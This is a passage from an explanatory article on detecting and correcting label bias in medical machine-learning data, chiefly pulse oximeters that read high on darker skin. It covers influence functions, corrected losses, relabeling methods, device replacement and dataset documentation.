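When a quarter of the outlines were shrunk, the model still drew women's faces at nearly full size, so its predictions disagreed with the shrunken outlines. When all of them were shrunk, the model learned to draw small outlines too, which matched the recorded labels but not the faces. An auditor with only the recorded labels would see almost the same rate of disagreement as in the clean dataset.

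Results on the other datasets were harder to interpret. One contained microscope images of cells, each with a tight outline and a looser one about 4% larger. The researchers tinted some images and gave them the looser outlines. The label error rate for tinted images was 10.2% before the change and 10.0% after, so the audit missed the added bias.

In IMA++, a set of skin-lesion photographs outlined by several people, the rate was 27.2% on darker skin and 13.9% on lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. They think differences in image difficulty or outlining style may explain the gap. Lesion size could also contribute, because an error of one pixel along the edge is a larger share of a small lesion, and in ISIC, a related collection, the outlined lesions were smaller on darker skin. The "darker" group in ISIC had no training images with an ITA of 10° or below, so we can learn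 little about dark skin from the comparison.

The researchers describe their metrics as signs of possible label bias, not measurements of annotation error, because a model's prediction can also differ from a label when the model is wrong or the image is difficult.

### Influence functions

Another kind of search starts from the model's mistakes and asks which training examples contributed to them. The direct method would be to remove one training example, retrain the model and see how its predictions change, but repeating this for every example takes too long. An *influence function* estimates the effect without retraining. For a training example j and a test example k,

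influence of j on k ≈ −(gradient of the loss on k) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on j)

The *loss* measures how wrong the model is about an example, and its gradient measures how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the training data curves around the trained model. Multiplying the gradient for j by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if j had slightly more weight in training. A positive result means that the extra weight on j would increase the model's loss on k, so j's label is suspect.

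Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested this on fours and nines from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They relabeled a random 20% of the nines in the training data as fours, about 1,190 images. Then they calculated each training image's average influence on the test images the model got wrong. At a suitable cut-off, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. That is roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so nearly all the flagged images were mislabeled.

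Jørgensen and colleagues repeated the experiment on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, changing 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. The wrong labels again tended to have higher influence, but many correct ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels, compared with all ten in a similar example from MNIST. They suggest that the model may not have learned the X-rays well enough, and that calculating the Hessian for only the model's last layer may have made the influence scores less reliable.

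Both experiments are easier than an audit of oximeter labels. The wrong labels were a random minority of one class, and the researchers altered only the training labels, so they could tell which test images the model had misclassified. If the same oximeter labels the test patients, a correct prediction for a patient the oximeter missed will count as a mistake. The search may then flag correctly labeled training patients whose data led the model to that prediction. The version by Adebayo and colleagues, which traces influence on a group's fairness metric, has the same problem if the test labels are biased.

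Suspicion scores based on influence can miss consistent errors. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared four such scores. The best one found randomly flipped labels well but did substantially worse when only one class had errors. The researchers also added a cluster of foreign images to each dataset, such as pictures of clothing among handwritten digits, and gave them one of the existing labels. The model they checked assigned the false label to all of these images, and none of the four scores could separate them from normal data.

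### When the error is the pattern

A small change to group B shows why the search misses a consistent error. The group still has 200 hypoxemic patients, now defined as those with a saturation of 92% or lower, and 80 of them are at 91% or 92%. The oximeter now has no scatter and reads exactly two points high for everyone in the group. It shows 93% or 94% for those 80 patients, so they are all labeled negative. The other 120 are labeled positive, so the miss rate is still 40%.

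| Group B | Random misses | Constant two-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives and negatives | 120 and 880 | 120 and 880 |
| Hypoxemic patients with a negative label | 80 | 80 |
| Their predicted probability of a positive label | 0.60 | 0 |
| The group's own threshold for "hypoxemic" | 0.60 | 1 |
| Wrong labels found | 80 | 0 |

With good inputs, the model learns that patients in group B are "hypoxemic" at 90% or below, and every label in the group fits that rule. Separate models for each group don't help, because each learns its own group's rule. Influence functions don't help either, since the model makes no apparent mistakes to trace. If one patient at 91% had the correct label, it would be the only label that didn't fit the rule.

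Real oximeter readings scatter as well as shift, so a search would probably find some of the errors. Which errors it finds depends on the patient. With a scatter of 2 points and a shift of 1.5, an oximeter misses about 60% of patients whose true saturation is 91%. Most of these patients therefore have the wrong label, and a search that flags labels that disagree with the more common one will flag the correct labels.

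A constant error can leave signs in data other than the oximeter's readings. In the earlier example of selective testing, 60 of group B's 80 hidden cases were breathing fast, as were 120 of its 800 patients with enough oxygen, so 20.5% of its recorded negatives breathed fast. If the same proportions hold in group A, which has 20 hidden cases, the share there is 16.5%. The gap is about twice its standard error, and the label is less closely linked to breathing in group B. But the patients an oximeter misses are often borderline. If only half as many of the hidden cases breathed fast, the shares would be 17.0% in B and 15.5% in A, a difference chance could easily produce.

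The auditor can combine many such signs by training a model on group A alone, without SpO2 as an input, and then applying it to group B. If the model predicts far more hypoxemia than group B's labels show, especially near the cut-off, the two groups' labels may follow different rules. A real difference between the groups could also cause this, for instance if asthma is more common in group B and makes patients breathe fast at normal oxygen levels.

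The search may also work when a group was measured with a mix of devices. Only some types of oximeter read high on dark skin, so a group's labels may come from both accurate and inaccurate ones. The wrong labels could then stand out against the correct ones, as the shrunken outlines did when they were a minority. The auditor should leave the device type out of the model's inputs, or the model may learn a separate rule for each type.

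### Acting on the result

If a search flags more labels in one group, the auditor has good reason to check that group with a better measurement. The check should include a random sample of unflagged labels, because the flagged ones cannot show how many errors the search missed. The auditor should not report the flagged rate as the group's error rate. It may be high because the model had fewer examples from that group or because the group's cases are harder, and some of the flagged labels may be correct.

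If a search flags few labels, or equally many in each group, then few labels contradict the patterns this model learned. This is useful evidence against scattered mistakes such as typing errors, provided the model predicts well, but it does not show that the instrument treats the groups equally. In another experiment on the face images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* simulated four annotators with different habits, which altered 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's. The search gave almost identical label error rates for the two groups, with a ratio of 0.98, even though the model's overlap with the correct outlines was 8.9 points lower for women.

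## Correcting the labels, the model or the instrument

Once an audit has found label bias, developers can shift the old readings, relabel patients or adjust the training. These fixes are cheap, but developers need to know the error well to make them. Developers can also get labels from a better measurement or readings from a better oximeter, which costs more but requires less knowledge of the error.

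### Subtracting the average error

If an oximeter reads 1.5 points high in one group, the obvious repair is to subtract 1.5 from that group's readings and apply the cut-off again. This requires a dataset that contains the readings, not only the "yes" or "no" labels.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) tested whether such an offset would work, using 218,000 pairs of readings from the eICU intensive care records. On average, oximeters read 2.60 points too high in Black patients and 1.58 points too high in White patients. Readings from Black patients were also more scattered, with 8.1% off by more than 10 points, compared with 4.9% for White patients.

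The researchers then calculated how well a single SpO2 reading detects an SaO2 below 88%.

| Patients and SpO2 cut-off | Hypoxemia detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| White, below 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black, below 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black, below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the cut-off by two points, which has the same effect as subtracting two points from every reading, nearly equalized detection, but Black patients then had more false alarms. No other offset equalized both the detection and false-alarm rates. For Asian patients, subtracting one point brought both rates close to those of White patients, although the data were much sparser.

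An example shows why an offset fails when readings scatter. Suppose an oximeter has no average error and a scatter of 2 points in one group, but reads 1.5 points high on average with a scatter of 3 points in another. A reading of 92% or lower counts as hypoxemic.

| | True value 90%: chance of a miss | True value 94%: chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Group with less scatter | 16% | 16% |
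| Group with more scatter, uncorrected | 43% | 12% |
| The same group, minus 1.5 points | 25% | 25% |
| The same group, minus 2.5 points | 16% | 37% |

Subtracting 1.5 points removes the average error, but the oximeter still misses more patients in the second group than in the first. Subtracting another point equalizes the misses but gives the second group more than twice as many false alarms as the first.

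Differences between the patients, rather than the oximeters, may explain some of the gap that Patwari and colleagues found. An SaO2 of 87% is harder to detect as hypoxemia than one of 75%, so if more of the hypoxemic Black patients were just below 88%, the oximeter would have missed more of them even if its errors were equal across groups. But the EXAKT study, which measured skin tone directly, also suggested that readings on darker skin lose information that a new cut-off can't restore.

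### Correcting by skin tone instead of race

Patwari and colleagues also object to using race for the correction. Medical formulas with separate settings for each race have typically led to better outcomes for White patients, some people belong to more than one racial group, and race does not determine skin color.

Correcting readings by race can also leave large errors. Suppose that, among patients recorded as Black, the oximeter reads 0.5 points high in the lighter-skinned half and 2.5 points high in the darker-skinned half, with a scatter of 2 points in both. Subtracting the average error of 1.5 points from every reading leaves the readings one point low on average in the lighter-skinned half and one point high in the darker-skinned half. For a true value of 90% and a cut-off of 92%, the chance of a miss is then 7% for the patients with lighter skin and 31% for those with darker skin.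 Subtracting each half's own average error would make it 16% for both.

Measured skin tone is therefore a better basis for correction, but the correction has to fit the device. The shift in readings with skin tone differed among the five oximeters in EXAKT, so an offset that suits one could overcorrect another.

A manufacturer could build the correction into the oximeter. *Monte Carlo Simulation of the Effect of Melanin Concentration on Light–Tissue Interactions* reports that a single calibration curve may not suit all skin tones, and calculates separate correction factors for moderate and dark skin. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, instead add melanin to the formula that converts the light ratio R into a percentage:

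SpO2 = aR² + (b + c₁m²)R + c

Here m is the share of the skin's outer layer that is melanin, and the other letters are constants. In their simulation, a curve fitted to the lightest skin had a maximum error of 46.67% across all skin tones and saturations from 50% to 100%. The new formula reduced the maximum to 3.21%, but the researchers fitted and checked it on the same simulated data.

The formula also requires a melanin estimate accurate to within 5%, and Ramella-Roman and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure skin tone. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier correction based on ITA that reduced errors on darker skin but increased them on other skin tones. Old datasets are also hard to correct because they usually contain SpO2 but not R, and manufacturers keep their calibration curves secret.

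### Correcting the loss during training

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Wang and colleagues use a corrected loss that allows for each group's miss rate and false alarm rate. If L₊ is the ordinary loss for a positive label and L₋ the loss for a negative one, then

corrected loss for a positive label = [(1 − false alarm rate) × L₊ − miss rate × L₋] / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

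corrected loss for a negative label = [(1 − miss rate) × L₋ − false alarm rate × L₊] / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Take five hypoxemic patients with identical inputs from group B of the running example, in which the oximeter misses 40% of cases and raises no false alarms. Three have a positive label and two have a negative one. A positive label has a corrected loss of (L₊ − 0.4L₋) / 0.6, and a negative label has a loss of L₋. The total is

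3 × (L₊ − 0.4L₋) / 0.6 + 2L₋ = 5L₊

which is the loss the model would have had with five correct labels.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates the developers put into it. If there are no false alarms, a flexible model learns a risk equal to the recorded share of positives divided by (1 − assumed miss rate). Among patients in group B with a true risk of 0.70, the recorded share is 0.42.

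| Assumed miss rate | Learned risk |
|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.42 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 40% (correct) | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.84 |

Wang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in the assumed rates increase the loss only slightly, but large mistakes can do harm. For example, if the labels were already correct, assuming a miss rate of 40% would turn a true risk of 0.35 into an estimate of 0.58, and a model with a cut-off of 0.50 would raise a needless alert.

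The researchers tested the method on the Adult census data after flipping 15% to 55% of the labels, depending on sex and income. They required every model to satisfy equalized odds. When they used the corrected loss, they also adjusted this requirement for the wrong labels. The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

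| Training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary loss | 83.8% | 0.5 points |
| Wrong labels, ordinary loss | 76.1% | 8.4 points |
| Wrong labels, corrected loss with the true error rates | 81.2% | 1.5 points |
| Wrong labels, corrected loss with estimated error rates | 76.0% | 1.4 points |
| Correct labels, corrected loss with estimated error rates | 77.0% | 3.5 points |

The corrected loss closed most of the gap, but with estimated error rates it did not improve accuracy. When the labels were already correct, it made the model less accurate and less fair. On a credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the gap grew from 2.7 to 11.8 points even with the true error rates, perhaps because the correction is exact only on average. Wang and colleagues warn that careless use on accurate labels could increase inequality.

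Oximeter labels violate the method's main assumption that errors are random within each group. Suppose the 40% miss rate in group B is the average of 10% among severely ill patients and 70% among borderline ones. For borderline patients with a true risk of 0.60, the recorded share is 0.18, and the correction raises it only to 0.30. For severely ill patients with a true risk of 0.90, the recorded share is 0.81, and the correction raises it to 1.35, an impossible value that in practice pushes the model toward certainty. The correction therefore helps least with the patients an oximeter is most likely to miss. A measurement model that shifts the diagnostic threshold would fit these errors better, but it also needs outside figures.

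### Relabeling patients automatically

Other methods change the labels before training. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) compares six of them on standard datasets with wrong labels added at different rates in two groups.

The method that restored the most original labels produced models that were hardly fairer than those trained on the wrong labels. This can happen because the restoration score counts every label, including those that were never wrong. In group B, 920 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so a method that changed nothing would score 92%.

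A method that relabeled people to match others with similar characteristics narrowed the gaps between groups the most, but it reduced accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that equally high false positive rates in two groups count as fair by this measure. The best compromise between fairness and accuracy was a method that relabeled a doubtful case only when two very different models gave it the same new label.

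They also tested models on labels they had corrected with the same method. For three of the six methods, the models then appeared better at ranking cases than they were, so a developer who corrects the training labels should not use the same method to correct the test labels.

The researchers chose the groups arbitrarily and used a cut-off of 0.50 throughout. The ranking of the methods may not hold for medical data, where the groups differ in more than their label errors.

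### Relabeling until the groups match

Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, propose a method that assumes the direction of the bias. It has three main steps:

1. Train a model only on the group that they assume receives favorable treatment.
2. Apply the model to the other group.
3. Change a negative label in that group to positive wherever the model predicts positive.

Developers can choose the model's threshold so that the two groups have nearly equal shares of positive labels. An optional second stage changes some of the favored group's positive labels to negative.

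Matching the groups' rates of positive labels is wrong if the groups really differ. Suppose one group of 1,000 patients has 200 positive labels, all correct, and another group of 1,000 has 120. To match them, the method has to change 80 negative labels in the second group to positive. If the oximeter missed 80 cases in that group, this restores the correct total. If the group is healthier and its labels were right, all 80 changes are errors. The false alarm rate in its labels rises from zero to 9%, and 40% of its positive labels are now wrong. The recorded data are the same in both situations, so the method can't distinguish them.

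Even when the true rates are equal, the method can change labels that were correct. Suppose 100 patients in group B each have a 70% risk of hypoxemia, and the oximeter detects 42 of the 70 who have it. That leaves 58 negative labels, of which 28 are wrong and 30 are right. A model trained on correct labels from the other group would predict "positive" for all 100 patients, so the method would change all 58 negative labels, correcting 28 and making the other 30 wrong.

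In tests on artificial data, Sengamedu and Pham report that the corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a simpler method. But they generated the true labels by the same rule in both groups, so the tests did not cover groups that really differ. They also report that their method made slightly more wrong changes than the simpler one. On three real datasets, they had no correct labels to compare with and judged success by how much closer the groups' positive rates became, which is what the method is designed to achieve.

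### Replacing the label

Developers who have arterial blood results can train on SaO2 instead of SpO2. This removes the oximeter's error from the labels without anyone having to estimate it, but it leaves far less data. Patwari and colleagues extracted 140 million SpO2 measurements from eICU, covering 196,000 intensive care stays, but only 335,000 SaO2 measurements, covering 73,000 stays. Doctors chose whom to test, so the tested patients are probably sicker than the others. A model that forecasts a drop in oxygen also requires labels for every minute of an operation, and arterial samples are too infrequent to provide them.

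Even when there are too few arterial results to train a model, they are useful for testing it and setting its cut-off. In the mammogram experiments, setting the cut-off using correct labels undid most of the harm to the largest group, but not to the small ones.

Using a later outcome as the label, such as death in the hospital, also avoids the oximeter's error but changes what the model predicts. If doctors successfully treated a patient's low oxygen, that patient would be labeled negative. The oximeter can still affect the outcome, because treatment can depend on its readings.

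Sometimes another sensor already measures the condition more directly. Sleep studies measure airflow as well as oxygen, but they often count a pause in breathing only if SpO2 falls far enough. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, in which oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the airflow-defined breathing events in Black participants than in White participants.

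An error that grows as oxygen saturation falls could cause this, but a constant error could not, because it would cancel out of the difference between two readings. If the oximeter reads 0.5 points high at a true saturation of 95% and 1.5 points high at 91%, a real drop of four points appears as three, and a rule that requires four does not count it.

Researchers could instead label events by airflow alone. But this would also count pauses that barely affect oxygen, and Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less during the events. Arterial samples taken during sleep could show whether it did, though few people would volunteer for them.

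### Replacing the oximeter

A better oximeter reduces the bias in future labels. Hospitals already have some choice, since only some models read higher on dark skin. Manufacturers are also releasing new devices. Medtronic (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared a version of its Nellcor system with a new processor, Nell-EQ, shortly after ISO published its revised standard. In its own study of 71 people, 20 of whom had dark skin, Medtronic found an ARMS of 1.33% to 1.69%.

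That is a good result, but it does not rule out a difference between skin tones, because ARMS does not show the direction of the errors. MedTech Dive reports that device companies claim their new oximeters have no disparity between skin tones. A buyer should ask these companies for the average error by skin tone at low saturations, preferably in patients with poor circulation.

Researchers are also working on the optics. In *Evaluation of a polarization-sensitive, dual-wavelength wearable photoplethysmography sensor*, Jakachira, Yan and colleagues (2025) use polarized light, whose waves vibrate in one direction. Light that bounces off the skin's surface keeps that direction, while light that scatters deeper in the tissue tends to lose it. A filter at right angles to that direction therefore blocks much of the surface reflection. In eight volunteers, this filter gave a stronger pulse signal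 than a parallel one at both red and infrared wavelengths. They did not test the accuracy of oxygen readings, and none of the volunteers had an ITA below −25°.

MacIsaac, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A Programmable Gain Calibration Method to Mitigate Skin Tone Bias*, estimate skin tone from a color image and amplify the signal accordingly. A stronger signal may reduce noise, but amplification multiplies the pulsing and steady parts of the signal equally, so it leaves R unchanged and can't remove the upward shift in the readings.

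### When the oximeter changes under a deployed model

A more accurate oximeter can improve an existing model's predictions, worsen them, or leave them unchanged. Suppose the old oximeter read two points high in group B and the new one is accurate.

| How the old readings entered the model | Effect of the new oximeter on group B |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Predictions stay too low until developers retrain the model |
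| Inputs only, with SaO2 labels | The model may have learned that 93% means 91%, so it now treats a correct 91% as 89% and raises too many alerts |
| Both inputs and labels | Readings fall by two points, so predicted risks rise, probably toward the correct values |

In the first case, the model may seem to have broken, although its predictions are the same. If it flagged the 120 patients in group B whom the old oximeter recorded as hypoxemic, its recorded sensitivity was 100%. The new oximeter records all 200 cases, so the recorded sensitivity falls to 60%. In the third case, staff may notice more alerts for group B and raise the cut-off to reduce them, which would undo the improvement.

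Hospitals can prepare by using the old and new oximeters on the same patients to learn how the readings differ. They should then retest the model by skin tone on the new readings before relying on it. Hospitals rarely replace every device at once, so the same patient could get different risk scores on two wards during the changeover.

The name of a bedside monitor may not identify the oximeter inside it. According to Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)*, that monitor contains a circuit board, Nell-EQ, that calculates SpO2 and passes it to the host system for display. A dataset should therefore record the oximeter's processor and finger sensor as well as the monitor's name.

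### Which correction to choose

The choice depends mostly on what the developers know about the error from outside the recorded labels.

| What is available | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original readings, device model, measured skin tone and the device's known error | Shift the readings | Unequal scatter remains |
| Each group's error rates from a reference sample | Corrected loss | The rates are wrong, or errors cluster near the cut-off |
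| Many arterial results, and a record of why doctors tested those patients | Train on SaO2 | A smaller, sicker set of patients |
| An outcome that matches the model's purpose | Train on that outcome | Treatment affects it |
| Time and money to collect new data | A more accurate oximeter | Old data stay biased, and existing models need retesting |
| Only the recorded labels | Leave the labels alone and report a range of possible error rates | The range may be too wide to be useful |

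### What a dataset's documentation should state

Later users can choose among these repairs only if the dataset's creators record enough about how they made the labels. At a minimum, the documentation should state:

- the rule that turns a reading into a label, including the cut-off and the treatment of missing values
- the make and model of the oximeter, its processor, sensor and software version, for each reading if they vary
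- where each reading came from (eICU, for example, contains both five-minute medians from the monitor and values that nurses typed in)
- each patient's skin tone, how and where on the body staff measured it, or a plain statement that only race is available
- how many patients in each group have a reference measurement, why they had it, and how long before or after the reading
- how many patients each exclusion rule removed from each group
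- the label error rates by group, with confidence intervals, or a statement that nobody has measured them
- any correction to the readings or labels, with the original values kept alongside

Ceccon and colleagues propose, as a proof of concept, a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of numbers that indicate underrepresentation, label bias and proxies for group membership. A developer can calculate it without outside data, which makes it practical as a warning, but without such data it can't establish whether an oximeter is biased or the groups really differ.

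According to Ceccon and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for "possible biases that are likely to [...] lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to show sufficient efforts to detect and reduce them. The Act does not specify how to do this or how much evidence is enough. A provider might therefore offer a fairness metric calculated on the recorded labels, which can miss the error entirely. A reference sample from each group would be much stronger evidence.
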